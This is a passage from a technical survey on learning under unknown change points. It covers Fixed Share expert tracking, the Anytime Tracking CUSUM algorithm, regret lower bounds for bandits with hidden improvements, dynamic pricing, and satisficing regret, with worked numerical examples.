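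The algorithm, Fixed Share, combines K forecasters, which this literature calls experts. It treats them as black boxes. For arm 2, one expert could always say 0.3 and another always 0.7. Each round has two steps. The learner first multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Call the result $v_i$. Every expert then gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the others share equally:

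$$w_i=(1-\alpha)\,v_i+\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\,(1-v_i).$$

The second step keeps the weight of the 0.7 expert from ever falling much below α, so that expert can gain most of the weight within a few dozen rounds. Without this step, the learner would react as slowly as the plain running total of log-likelihood ratios.

The guarantee has the same one-line proof as before. Fixed Share makes exactly the forecasts of a learner that hedges over all sequences of experts, where a sequence with S switches has a starting weight of

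$$\frac1K\Big(\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\Big)^{S}(1-\alpha)^{T-1-S}.$$

Fixed Share's loss can exceed that sequence's loss by at most minus the logarithm of this weight. If the learner knows S and T, it can set α = S/(T − 1). The bound is then roughly S log(T/S) + S for the timing of the switches, plus log K + S log(K − 1) for which experts to use.

A learner that doesn't know S has to guess α, and the consequences are lopsided. Here are the bounds for two experts and 10,000 rounds:

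| Switching rate α | Extra log loss, one change | Extra log loss, five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant rate, S/(T − 1) | 10.9 | 43.7 |
| 0.01 | 105.8 | 124.2 |
| 0.000001 | 14.5 | 69.8 |
| 1/t in round t | 19.1 | 56.0 |

An assumed change rate of 0.01 is right for a change every 100 rounds. If there is only one change, hedging against more adds about 0.01 to the learner's loss in every round. A rate that is far too low adds much less in total, because the extra loss comes only when a change happens and is only the logarithm of the factor by which the rate is too low.

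The last row needs no guess at all. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, show that with a rate of 1/t the extra loss is at most

$$\log K+S\log(K-1)+(S+1)\log T,$$

although the learner knows neither S nor T. The rate works because the factors (1 − 1/t) telescope. Their product from round $t_1+1$ to round $t_2$ is $t_1/t_2$, so a long stretch without changes costs only a logarithm. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, takes another route and learns α from the data. The extra loss is then the same as for estimating the probability of a biased coin, roughly half of log T plus a constant, but the method needs memory proportional to KT.

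Adamskiy and colleagues also found that two other natural methods make the same forecasts as Fixed Share with a suitable sequence of rates. One starts a fresh copy of the learner in every round and averages all the copies. The other adds, for every expert and every round, a virtual expert that stays inactive until that round and copies the real expert afterwards. They then studied how small the regret against the best expert for each interval of rounds can be on all intervals at once. For log loss, they found that for any algorithm, some version of Fixed Share has worst-case guarantees that are at least as good. Giving up the guarantees on early intervals hardly improves those on later ones.

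So for log loss, adapting without a prior adds little to the loss bound. In the table, a learner given no information about the number of changes has a bound of 56.0, compared with 43.7 for the informed learner. The experts must include good forecasts for each stretch, but this is a mild requirement for arm 2. With 99 experts whose fixed forecasts are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, the best bound for one change rises only from 10.9 to 19.4.

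Upper bounds of this kind also hold for squared error, up to a constant factor, when the data and forecasts are bounded. If the loss in each round is at most 1, an algorithm by Herbster and Warmuth has an extra loss that does not depend on the horizon and is of order S log K + S log(L/S), where L is the total loss of the best sequence of experts.

### One change in a mean

Often the learner has no natural list of experts. A ride-hailing company that forecasts demand in one district sees a noisy count every five minutes, and after a storm or a concert the average can jump to any level. Gafni and colleagues use this as one of their motivating examples. Their learner predicts the mean $\mu_t$ before each round, and its loss is the square of its error. The observations are independent, and the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution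 with variance σ². The learner knows σ and knows that the means stay within some distance M of one another, but it doesn't know M or the means themselves.

A learner that sees every outcome makes errors even when the distribution never changes. The average of $n$ observations has a squared error of about σ²/n, and these errors add up to about σ² log T over T rounds, or 9.8σ² for 10,000 rounds. To isolate the effect of an unknown change time, Gafni and colleagues consider a learner that is given the means before and after the change and knows that at most one change, of size Δ, will occur. They show that its total squared error is still at least a constant times σ² log T in the worst case.

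Their proof cuts the horizon into $m$ windows of ℓ rounds each. The learner "jumps" in a window if its forecast is closer to the new mean than to the old one in at least half of the rounds. A learner that jumps without a change loses at least ℓΔ²/8, since its forecast is off by at least Δ/2 in at least ℓ/2 rounds. A learner that fails to jump when the change comes at the start of the window loses at least as much, for the same reason. The proof then splits learners into two kinds.

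A nervous learner jumps with probability above 1/(2m) in every window even when nothing changes. Its needless jumps cost at least

$$m\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\cdot\frac{\ell\Delta^2}{8}=\frac{\ell\Delta^2}{16}.$$

Any other learner has at least one window in which it jumps with probability at most 1/(2m) if nothing changes. Put the change at the start of that window. The ℓ observations in it carry only ℓΔ²/(2σ²) of KL divergence between "change" and "no change". To raise the probability of a jump from 1/(2m) to one half, the learner needs at least ½ log(m/2). So if

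$$\ell\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac m2,$$

the learner fails to jump at least half the time, and again loses at least ℓΔ²/16.

A learner steady enough to avoid false alarms needs on the order of (σ²/Δ²) log T rounds to react to a change, and it incurs about Δ² of excess loss in each. With windows of about this length, ℓΔ² is of order σ² log T, so it does not depend on Δ, just as under log loss.

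The proof gives the right rate of growth, but the loss it guarantees is very small. For T = 10,000, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the longest windows that satisfy the condition have 21 rounds, and the guaranteed loss is 0.33. A learner using CUSUM with a threshold of log T would take about 74 rounds to react and lose about 18.

### How one missed change hides the next

If the learner must also estimate the means, a sequence with several changes is harder than several separate problems with one change each, because after a missed change, the average the learner uses to test for the next change mixes data from before and after the missed one.

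If σ = 1 and the mean is 0 for 50 rounds and then 1 for the next 50, a cautious learner can easily miss the change. If the mean then falls to 0.2, the true drop is 0.8, but a learner that missed the first change compares new outcomes with its average over all 100 rounds, which is 0.5, and sees a drop of only 0.3. A fall to 0.5 would not show up in this comparison. Gafni and colleagues call this effect endogenous confounding because the learner's own misses cause it.

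Much of the earlier work avoided the problem by assuming that every change is large enough, or far enough from the next, to be detectable. For example, *Tracking the Mean of a Piecewise Stationary Sequence* (Ganesan, 2024) tracks the mean with a single weighted average, but requires a known minimum time between changes. Gafni and colleagues make no such assumption, accept that the learner will miss some changes, and study how much worse it performs as a result.

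### The Anytime Tracking CUSUM algorithm

Their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM or ATC, forecasts with the plain average of all observations since its last restart, at round $r$. Before each forecast, it checks whether that average still makes sense. For every split point $k$ since the restart, it compares the average before the split with the average after it:

$$\hat D_{k,t}=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{(k-r)(t-k)}{t-r}}\;\big|\bar X_{r:k-1}-\bar X_{k:t-1}\big|.$$

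The square root makes splits comparable. If nothing has changed, the signed difference at each split behaves like a single noise term with variance at most 1, however unequal the two sides are. Despite its name, this statistic is closer to the GLR scan for unknown distributions than to Page's CUSUM. For normal data, $\hat D^2/2$ is exactly the GLR score for the same split.

ATC restarts when the largest of these values reaches the threshold

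$$\gamma_t=\sqrt{6\log(t-r)+2\log\frac1{\alpha_r}+2\log\frac{\pi^2}{3}},\qquad \alpha_r=\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2r^2}.$$

Here α is the average number of false alarms the user will tolerate over the whole run, however long it lasts. The threshold has to grow because every new round adds another split point and so another chance of a false alarm. With α = 0.05 and no restart so far, the threshold is 6.1 after 100 rounds and 8.0 after 10,000. When ATC restarts, it keeps only the latest observation and discards the rest, including the data that revealed the change. ATC requires the value of σ, but not T, S or M.

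As a rough example, suppose σ = 1 and the mean rises by 1 after 5,000 of 10,000 rounds. Ignoring chance fluctuations, ATC restarts about 61 rounds after the change, and its total loss is about 79. About 60 of that comes from the delay and the rest from learning the two means. A learner that knew the change time would lose about 19, and one that never restarted would lose about 2,500.

### Why undetected changes are cheap

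For every environment with S changes, the expected loss of ATC is at most a constant times

$$\sigma^2(S+1)\log T+M^2S$$

when α is fixed. The first term includes the cost of learning a new mean after each restart, and there are at most S + 1 + α stretches between restarts on average. The M² term arises because the learner must make its first forecast after a change before it has seen any new data, and may be off by as much as M.

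The harder part is to show that missed changes don't ruin the bound. Suppose a change comes when ATC has $a$ observations since its last restart, and let Δ be the distance from the average of their true means to the new mean. After $b$ new observations, old data still pull the forecast away from the truth by $\frac{a}{a+b}\Delta$. The squares of these errors over $B$ further rounds add up to at most

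$$\Delta^2+\frac{aB}{a+B}\,\Delta^2 .$$

Apart from noise, the second term is σ² times the square of the test statistic at the true change point, so the loss that builds up after a change is proportional to the evidence for it. Until ATC restarts, the statistic is below the threshold, so the loss is at most of order σ² log T, except in rare chance events.

This argument also holds if the $a$ old observations already contain an undetected change, because Δ is measured from their mixed average. In the example where the mean goes from 0 to 1 to 0.2, the mixed average of 0.5 makes the last change hard to detect but is still a tolerable forecast. The old data add at most about 9 to the total loss after that change, no matter how long the mean stays at 0.2.

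Gafni and colleagues also prove that, leaving noise aside again, confounding lowers the squared statistic for the new change by at most the squared statistic that the missed change had reached. In the same example, with unlimited waiting, the squared statistic at the last change point could reach 32 against a clean reference and 9 against the mixed one. This drop of 23 is less than the 25 that the missed change had reached. ATC can therefore recover after a miss, because it would have detected any change with enough evidence to do lasting harm.

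Changes close in size to the detection threshold add the most to the learner's loss. Much smaller changes add little, and the learner restarts quickly after much larger ones.

In simulations with five changes, two of them only ten rounds apart, the average loss grew linearly with log T for horizons from 600 to 9,000. In a run of 1,200 rounds, ATC missed two changes in a row but still detected the next. In a test with one change of 0.75σ, a fixed threshold of 4.81 did better than ATC's growing threshold on short horizons, but fell behind on longer ones as its false alarms accumulated. ATC also needs a good estimate of σ. On server data, an underestimate caused constant restarts.

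### How much of this is unavoidable

No learner can do much better. Gafni and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of any learner is at least a constant times

$$\sigma^2(S+1)\log\frac{T}{S+1},$$

provided M is not too small compared with σ. One half of the proof repeats the window argument in S separate blocks. The other half gives the learner all the change times and hides only the means. It then has to learn S + 1 means from scratch, and that alone already costs this much. For a learner with unknown means, not knowing the change times therefore adds at most a constant factor when changes are few and M is comparable to σ. In the example above, the factor was about four.

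A gap remains between log T in the upper bound and log(T/(S + 1)) in the lower bound. Over 10,000 rounds, the difference is minor with 10 changes (9.2 versus 6.8) but larger with 1,000 (9.2 versus 2.3). Gafni and colleagues conjecture that a learner told S and T could close the gap by restarting at least every T/(S + 1) rounds, but it is not known whether a learner without this information could. For the problem with a fixed list of experts, Adamskiy and colleagues cite a method that reaches the smaller order without being given S. It averages Fixed Share over many switching rates, though it seems to need computing time that grows with √t in each round.

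### When the loss is not squared

All these logarithms depend on how the loss is measured. If the loss is the absolute error instead of its square, Gafni and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that the worst-case loss is at least of order √(ST). A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Leaving out logarithms, the learner still needs about σ²/Δ² rounds to notice a change, but now loses Δ in each, so the change adds about σ/Δ · σ = σ²/Δ to the total loss. This amount grows as Δ shrinks, until the delay fills the whole stretch of T/S rounds at Δ = σ√(S/T). Each change then adds σ√(T/S), and S changes add σ√(ST). With σ = 1, five changes and 10,000 rounds, this is about 224.

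Fixed Share has a similar guarantee, of order √(ST log(KT/S)), for general losses between 0 and 1. In this setting it needs a learning rate as well as a switching rate, and *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) explains that the best values of both depend on how much the sequence of experts shifts.

A learner that chooses between arms is in this position, because it loses Δ, not Δ², in each round it plays the wrong arm. Its worst-case regret under full feedback is therefore of order √(ST), up to logarithms, but a change of a fixed, noticeable size still adds little regret. If the learner in the two-armed example saw arm 2's reward in every round and knew the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, it could switch arms about 27 rounds after the change. It would lose 0.2 in expected reward per round until then, or about 5.4 in total.

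## What does one unknown change cost a learner that sees only its own choices?

Suppose the learner in the two-armed example sees only the reward of the arm it plays. It knows that arm 2's reward probability may rise permanently from 0.3 to 0.7 at some unannounced round, while arm 1's stays at 0.5. Arm 1's rewards don't depend on the change, so the learner can detect it only by playing arm 2. Each play of arm 2 before the change loses 0.2 in reward on average.

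Only improvements are hard to detect. If arm 1 got worse instead, the learner would see the change in rewards it was already collecting. The problem is therefore much easier when rewards can only fall, as Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) show in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*.

### The price of looking

Suppose the learner plays arm 2 as a probe in a random fraction p of the rounds and plays arm 1 in the rest. If nothing changes, the probes lose 0.2 × 10,000p = 2,000p over the whole horizon.

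CUSUM needs about 27 observations of arm 2 after the change to detect it. With one probe every 1/p rounds on average, collecting them takes 27/p rounds. The learner loses 0.2 in nearly all of these rounds, or 5.4/p in total. Its expected loss is therefore at most about

$$2{,}000\,p+\frac{5.4}{p}.$$

| Probing rate p | Loss from probes | Rounds until detection | Loss from the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
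| 0.01 | 20 | 2,700 | 540 | 560 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 1,350 | 270 | 310 |
| 0.052 | 104 | 520 | 104 | 208 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 270 | 54 | 254 |
| 0.3 | 600 | 90 | 18 | 618 |

The total is smallest when the two losses are equal, at p = √(5.4/2,000) ≈ 0.052, or one probe in about 19 rounds. The learner then detects the change after about 520 rounds and loses about 208 in total. It would lose about 5 if it could see both arms, and nothing if it knew the time of the change.

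The figure of 208 applies when the change comes late. If the change comes after round 5,000, the learner has made only half of its planned probes by then and loses about 156 in total. If the change never comes, the learner loses 104. But the learner has to choose p in advance and can't assume the change will come early.

The learner can do slightly better with small adjustments. For example, it can stop probing in the last 520 rounds, when even an improvement it never notices would lose at most 104. This saves about 5. It can also lower the alarm threshold. The delay of 27 observations is for a CUSUM that may raise a false alarm once in 10,000 observations, and this learner makes only about 520 probes. If it raised the alarm once ones led zeros by eight, the delay would be about 18 probes and the total would fall to about 170. False alarms would be more common but would lose little, because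 a learner that switches to arm 2 by mistake sees that arm's poor rewards in every round and soon switches back.

### How the loss grows

Let Δ be the gap between the arms, with arm 1 better by Δ before the change and worse by Δ after it, and let m be the number of observations needed to detect the change. The learner's loss is then about ΔpT + Δm/p. The best probing rate is √(m/T), and the loss at this rate is

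$$2\Delta\sqrt{mT}.$$

The loss now grows with the square root of the horizon T, whereas under full feedback it is only Δm, which grows with log T. If the example runs for a million rounds and the threshold is raised to keep false alarms equally rare over that period, the learner needs about 41 observations of arm 2. It loses about 2,550, compared with about 8 if it could see both arms.

As under log loss, a smaller gap doesn't make the change cheaper, because slower detection cancels the lower loss per round. If arm 2 goes from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, each probe loses only 0.1, but the learner needs about 114 of them to detect the change. The best probing rate is now about one round in nine, and the total loss is about 213, almost the same as before. For small gaps around a reward probability of one half, m is about log T/(8Δ²), so the loss is about

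$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\log T}$$

whatever the gap. The formula stops applying only when the gap is below about 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. At that point even constant probing would be too slow, and the learner does better to stay on arm 1 and accept the small loss.

Under bandit feedback, the loss is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when the gap is large, whereas under full feedback it reaches that order only when the gap is tiny.

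The loss grows with the number of arms. With K arms, any of the K − 1 inferior ones might improve, so the learner has to divide its probes among them, and detection takes K − 1 times as long for the same p. With the best p, the loss grows by a factor of √(K − 1). For ten arms, nine of them like arm 2, the best p means a probe about every six rounds, and the loss is about 620.

### Why no learner can avoid the trade-off

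A learner could probe in bursts or base its probing on the rewards it has seen, instead of probing at a constant random rate. Garivier and Moulines proved in 2008 that no strategy avoids the trade-off, and they published a revised proof in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011).

They start with a bandit problem in which nothing changes and compare it with versions in which one of the inferior arms becomes the best for a while. For any learner, the expected regret averaged over the changed versions satisfies

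$$R_{\text{changed}}\;\ge\; C\,\frac{T}{R_{\text{unchanged}}},$$

so at least one changed version is that bad. The constant C depends on the reward distributions but not on the horizon or the learner. The theorem requires that the learner plays the inferior arm neither too rarely nor too often in the unchanged problem. For the two-armed example, this means between about 21 and 7,400 times in 10,000 rounds.

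The proof divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds and picks one block at random in which arm 2 improves. Arm 2 gives a reward with probability 0.7 in that block and 0.3 in all the others. Let N be the expected number of times the learner plays arm 2 if nothing changes. Each of these plays loses 0.2 in expected reward, so N is five times the learner's regret in the unchanged problem. There are T/τ blocks, so the average block contains only Nτ/T plays of arm 2.

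The learner can get evidence of the improvement only from plays of arm 2 inside the chosen block. Each of them contributes 0.339 to the KL divergence between the learner's records with and without the improvement. For an average block, the divergence is therefore

$$D=0.339\,\frac{N\tau}{T}.$$

The relevant plays are those the learner would make if nothing had changed. It may well play arm 2 more often, but only after it detects the improvement.

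Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event differs by at most √(D/2) between two distributions with KL divergence D. The improvement can therefore raise the expected number of plays of arm 2 in the block by at most τ√(D/2). If D is small, the learner stays on arm 1 for much of the block and loses 0.2 in each of those rounds.

A longer block increases the loss if the learner misses the improvement, but also gives the learner more chances to notice it. The best block length makes D equal to 8/9, so √(D/2) is 2/3. The learner then plays arm 2 in at most about two thirds of the block and arm 1 in the rest.

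For example, suppose a learner plays arm 2 about 100 times in 10,000 rounds when nothing changes, for a regret of 20. The best block length is then 262 rounds, and the proof shows that the expected loss when the improvement comes is at least about 17. If the learner plays arm 2 half as often, the block can be twice as long and this lower bound doubles. The constant in the bound is far from tight, since a learner that spreads its 100 plays evenly makes only two or three of them in the block and would probably miss the improvement, losing about 52.

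This construction has two change points, because arm 2 improves at the start of the block and returns to 0.3 at the end. Only the first is essential, because the learner's choices inside the block can't depend on what happens afterwards. It would lose at least as much if arm 2 stayed at 0.7 for good. Garivier and Moulines note that the theorem also covers learners that randomize their choices.

This bound holds even if the learner knows both reward distributions, the length of the blocks and that at most one block is special, as long as it doesn't know whether there is a special block and, if so, which one.

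### A floor of √T, even with large gaps

A learner can make T/R small only by accepting a large regret R in the unchanged problem, so the larger of the two regrets is always at least √(CT). In the two-armed example with 10,000 rounds, the constants from the proof give a lower bound of about 18, well below the probing learner's regret of 208, but both numbers grow in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors.

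Possible changes take away most of the advantage of having arms that are easy to tell apart. If the arms never change and the gap between them stays fixed as the horizon grows, a learner like UCB has regret of only order log T. In the construction with a hidden improvement, the gap stays at 0.2 however long the horizon is, yet the floor on regret is of order √T. Bandits that never change also have a floor of this order, but it relies on smaller gaps. Mendelson and Tadmor cite the classical result that for every learner, some unchanging problem with K arms gives regret of at least √(KT)/20. The gaps in that problem shrink as the horizon grows, so that T rounds are barely enough to tell the arms apart.

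If a learner's regret is of order log T when nothing changes, its regret is therefore at least of order T/log T in some changed version of the problem. Mendelson and Tadmor illustrate this with two noiseless arms, one giving 0.5 and the other 0. UCB plays the second arm on the order of log T times, so there must be a stretch of order T/log T rounds in which it never plays that arm. If the second arm rises to 1 at the start of this stretch, UCB continues as before and loses 0.5 in every round until the stretch ends.

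The theorem also implies that a learner that guarantees regret of order √T whatever happens must have regret of at least order √T when nothing changes. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, conclude from this that a learner should keep playing every arm regularly, even a clearly inferior one, for example once every √(KT/S) rounds, up to a constant factor. Garivier and Moulines show that two versions of UCB that discount or drop old rewards come within logarithmic factors of the √T lower bound if the number of changes is known in advance.

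Not every lower bound for changing bandits measures the price of an unknown change time. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, prove that for rewards with noise level σ, the worst-case regret with up to S changes is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{27}\sqrt{(K-1)(S+1)\,T}.$$

All the problems in the proof have the same change points, so the bound applies even to a learner that knows exactly when the changes happen. Such a learner still has to find out which arm is best after each change, which is hard if the gaps between the arms are tiny.

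Not knowing the change times therefore increases regret mainly when the gaps are large. A learner that knew the times could restart UCB at each change and have regret of order K(S + 1) log(T)/Δ. Huang and colleagues also prove a logarithmic lower bound for problems with gaps of at least Δ, which again applies even if the learner knows the change times. They suspect that no learner can match this bound without knowing the times, but leave the question open. The √T lower bound supports their suspicion, since it holds for fixed gaps with only two changes.

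### One permanent change, without noise

The argument with hidden blocks requires noisy rewards. If arm 2 gave a reward of exactly 0.3 before the change and exactly 0.7 after it, a single probe would reveal whether the change had happened, the KL divergence would be infinite, and Pinsker's inequality would give no useful bound. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that the trade-off persists even without noise and determines its size up to a constant factor.

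In this problem, the incumbent arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the K − 1 other arms starts at 1/2 − g. At some round, the reward of one of the others may rise to 1/2 + g and stay there. The learner knows all the initial rewards, the value of g, and that at most one arm will improve. It doesn't know whether or when an arm will improve, or which one. With g = 0.2 and K = 2, this is the two-armed example without noise.

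Suppose the learner is willing to lose at most r in expectation if nothing changes. For horizons of at least 16K rounds, the smallest worst-case regret it can then guarantee if one arm improves is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\left\{gT,\;\; g\sqrt{(K-1)T}+\frac{g^2(K-1)T}{r+g(K-1)}\right\}.$$

Zhang calls this curve a frontier because a learner can move along it, lowering one regret by raising the other, but can't get more than a constant factor below it.

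A simple policy achieves it. The learner probes a random inferior arm with a fixed probability in each round and switches permanently as soon as it sees a reward of 1/2 + g. In the two-armed example with 10,000 rounds, its loss from probes is r = 2,000p and its mean delay is 1/p rounds, which adds a loss of 0.2/p = 400/r:

| Loss if nothing changes (r) | Average rounds between probes | Loss from the delay | Loss with one change, at most |
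|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no probes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 400 | 401 |
| 5 | 400 | 80 | 85 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 8 | 58 |

Without noise, the lowest total is 40, compared with 208 in the noisy example. The ratio is √27, because with noise the learner needs 27 probes to detect the change instead of one. The total grows with √T even without noise, because the learner still has to probe to detect the change.

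The proof that no learner can do much better needs no statistics beyond averages. Until the learner plays the improved arm, it sees the same rewards as in the unchanged problem and so makes the same choices. If it would play arm 2 on N occasions when nothing changes, these plays cut the horizon into N + 1 stretches, and an improvement goes unnoticed until the stretch in which it falls has ended. For a randomly chosen change time, the average wait is at least about

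$$\frac{T}{2(N+1)}$$

when N is small compared with T. Even spacing achieves this minimum, while uneven spacing makes the average wait longer, because a random change is more likely to fall in a long stretch than in a short one. With 100 plays in 10,000 rounds, the average wait is at least about 49 rounds, for a loss of just under 10. The worst change time must be at least as bad as the average one.

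More probing can reduce the learner's delay, but it eventually stops helping because the probes themselves add regret. If the change comes in the last round, the learner makes the same probes as it would if nothing had changed, so its regret is at least r − g.

The choice of r matters even more on longer horizons. With a million rounds, a learner allowed to lose 200 if nothing changes loses at most about 400 if arm 2 improves. Under the same policy, a learner limited to a loss of log T, or about 14, if nothing changes can lose about 2,900 if arm 2 improves. This is again the difference between √T and T/log T, here for a single permanent change.

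The same frontier applies if the improvement may be temporary. The learner follows the improved arm until its reward drops, then returns to the incumbent permanently. Noticing the drop adds at most g to its loss.

The lower bound also applies to learners that know less, because they can't do better than one that has been told the initial rewards and the size of the improvement. The simple policy, however, relies on there being only one improvement. It stops probing after the first detection, so it would never detect a second arm that improved later. Zhang leaves open the corresponding frontier for general problems with noise.

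### What it is worth to know how much will change

Some papers limit the total size of the changes instead of their number. They take the largest change in any arm's mean reward at each round, add these up over all rounds, and require the sum to be at most B, the variation budget. Arm 2's rise from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 0.4 to this sum.

For rewards without noise, Zhang proves that the best worst-case regret of a learner that is told B is, up to a constant factor,

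$$\min\left\{T,\;\;K+\sqrt{KT}\,\min\big(B,\sqrt B\big)\right\}.$$

If B is zero, the learner tries each arm once and then always plays the best one. Its regret is at most K, however long the horizon.

A small positive budget is also useful, because it lets the learner safely ignore some arms. After trying each arm once, the learner discards every arm that is more than 2B below the best reward it has seen. A discarded arm couldn't overtake the best one even if it improved by B and the best one fell by B. In the two-armed example without noise, a learner that knows B = 0.05 could discard arm 2 at once, since the gap is 0.2 and can shrink by at most 0.1. The remaining arms are never more than 4B worse than the best arm, so trying them loses little reward. The learner then divides the remaining rounds into intervals, tries each remaining arm once at the start of each interval, and plays the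 best of them until the next interval.

A learner that doesn't know B can't match these rates for every B at once. Suppose its regret is always within a factor F of the regret of the learner that knows the budget. When nothing changes, its regret is then at most about FK. With a single improvement of fixed size, it is at most about F√(KT), up to a constant. But the frontier requires the product of these two regrets to be at least of order KT when probing is this infrequent. So

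$$F^2K\sqrt{KT}\gtrsim KT,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad F\gtrsim\left(\frac TK\right)^{1/4}.$$

This lower bound holds for every learner that doesn't know the budget, including those designed for arbitrary changes. Zhang doesn't claim that a learner can achieve the same factor in general. Because the constant in the proof is 1/128, the bound on F exceeds 1 only when there are more than about 270 million rounds per arm, so the result is mainly about growth on very long horizons.

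The factor is large because, when nothing changes, a learner given B = 0 stops exploring after K rounds, while a learner that must detect improvements has to keep exploring. With one possible improvement, a learner can still achieve regret of order √(KT) whether or not the improvement occurs. This is also the best possible order for a learner given only the information that one improvement of fixed size may occur.

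## When is a single change cheap to handle?

Under bandit feedback, a learner loses much less reward when the arm it is playing gets worse than when another arm improves unseen. Suppose arm 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while arm 2 stays at 0.3. The learner loses 0.2 per round until it reacts, just as when arm 2 improves, but each reward from arm 1 now adds an average of 0.368 to the CUSUM statistic, which reaches the alarm threshold of 9.21 after about 25 rounds. The total loss is about 5, compared with 208 when arm 2 improved unseen.

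A hidden change can also do little harm if the incumbent remains good enough. Studies of pricing, recommendation and control have identified conditions under which every change either can be detected from the incumbent's rewards or does little harm.

### Pricing with known demand

A seller who quotes each customer a price faces a bandit problem in which the arms are prices. Each customer has a private maximum price and buys if the quoted price is no higher. In *On the Minimax Complexity of Pricing in a Changing Environment*, Besbes and Zeevi (2011) study a seller who knows the distribution of these maximum prices before and after a change, but not when the change comes. Regret is the revenue lost compared with a seller who knows the time of the change in advance. Besbes and Zeevi prove lower bounds on the worst-case regret and give pricing policies whose regret is of the same order. They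 also examine when a seller has to experiment with prices to detect the change as well as possible.

An example shows why experiments are sometimes necessary. Suppose 10,000 customers arrive one by one, and their maximum prices initially lie evenly between £0 and £20. The best price is £10, at which half of them buy and the shop earns £5 per customer on average. Here are two ways the market might change:

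| Maximum prices after the change | Share who buy at £10 | New best price | Loss per customer from staying at £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 to £14 | 29% | £7.00 | £0.64 |
| £5 to £15 | 50% | £7.50 | £0.63 |

The two changes cost the shop almost the same amount per customer. If customers become poorer, as in the first row, the share who buy at £10 falls from 50% to 29%. CUSUM detects this after about 97 customers, and the shop loses about £62. If customers become more alike, as in the second row, half of them still buy at £10. A shop that keeps charging £10 therefore gets no evidence of the change, and it loses about £3,100 if the change comes halfway through.

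To detect the second change, the shop must charge a different price. At £9, 55% of customers buy before the change and 60% after it. The shop loses 5p per customer before the change, then 22p on each of the roughly 1,800 customers it needs to detect it. The total loss is at most about £900.

Using a price closer to £10 doesn't avoid the problem. If the price differs from £10 by a small amount $d$ pounds, the shop loses about $0.05d^2$ per customer before the change and gains about $0.005d^2$ of evidence per customer after it. Halving $d$ cuts both to a quarter, so the shop still loses about £10 for each unit of evidence. As with probes of arm 2, the best balance gives a loss of order √(T log T). With the visible change, the loss is only of order log T.

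How hard a single change is to handle therefore depends on whether the old and new demand curves cross at the shop's current price. A general fall in demand is visible at any price, but a change in customers' price sensitivity may not be visible at the current one.

Knowing both demand curves is a strong assumption. A seller who doesn't know them must experiment even if demand never changes, and according to Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing under Non-Stationarity*, that seller's loss already has a lower bound of order √T. One hidden change therefore doesn't increase the order of the loss. For S changes, they prove a lower bound of order √(ST). When the number of relevant customer and product features is fixed, their policy, which experiments more often after each change it detects, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

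Zhao and colleagues also analyse data from an online car-loan company and find three change points. Besbes and Zeevi had split the same data into two six-month periods and found that borrowers responded to interest rates differently in each.

Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand*, study a seller facing demand whose level and sensitivity to price can both change in unknown ways. They show that the seller can do substantially better when demand changes in bursts than when it drifts, even though a burst can make all past data worthless at once. The seller can test for a sudden change and start again, but a slow drift can reduce revenue while being practically undetectable.

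### Settling for good enough

Suppose the learner in the two-armed example needs only an arm that gives a reward with probability at least 0.4. Arm 1 does so throughout. If arm 2's reward probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a learner that stays on arm 1 misses the improvement but still meets its target.

Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, analyse this kind of goal. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good-enough option. With a target θ, the regret is

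$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;\theta-\mu_t(a_t)\big),$$

so the learner loses nothing while it plays an arm at or above the target. They assume that at least one arm is strictly above the target at all times, though it need not be the same arm.

If nothing changes, the regret can stay below a constant however long the horizon is. SIMPLE-SAT, a simple algorithm by Michel and colleagues, achieves this. It tries each arm once, and from then on plays the arm with the highest average if that average is at least the target θ, and a random arm otherwise. A bad arm's average can stay above the target only by luck, and on average it falls below after a limited number of plays. A good arm's average has a fair chance of never falling below the target. The learner doesn't have to keep checking whether another arm is slightly better.

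The same algorithm, SIMPLE-SAT, can do badly after a single change. Suppose θ = 0.5 and it plays an arm with reward probability 0.7 for 5,000 rounds. The probability then falls to 0.3, while another arm's rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The first arm's average reward doesn't fall to 0.5 until the learner has played it 5,000 more times, for a total loss of 1,000 relative to θ.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that is always either searching or following a leader. During a search, it plays the arms in turn. For each arm it averages the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of the rewards it has stored, and subtracts from each average of $w$ rewards a safety margin of

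$$\sqrt{\frac{2(4\log T+\log K)}{w}}.$$

If one of the results is at least θ, the arm becomes the leader. The algorithm then clears that arm's stored rewards and plays only that arm, computing the same kind of recent averages. These averages use short windows so that old rewards don't hide a drop in its rewards. If one of them is below θ even after the margin is added, the algorithm clears the leader's rewards and searches again.

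While the leader is good, the algorithm makes no probes and has no regret. It would miss an improvement in another arm, but that adds no regret under this measure. If the leader falls below the target, the algorithm can detect the drop from the rewards it is already collecting. For fixed distances from the target and a fixed number of arms, the regret is therefore at most of order (S + 1) log T.

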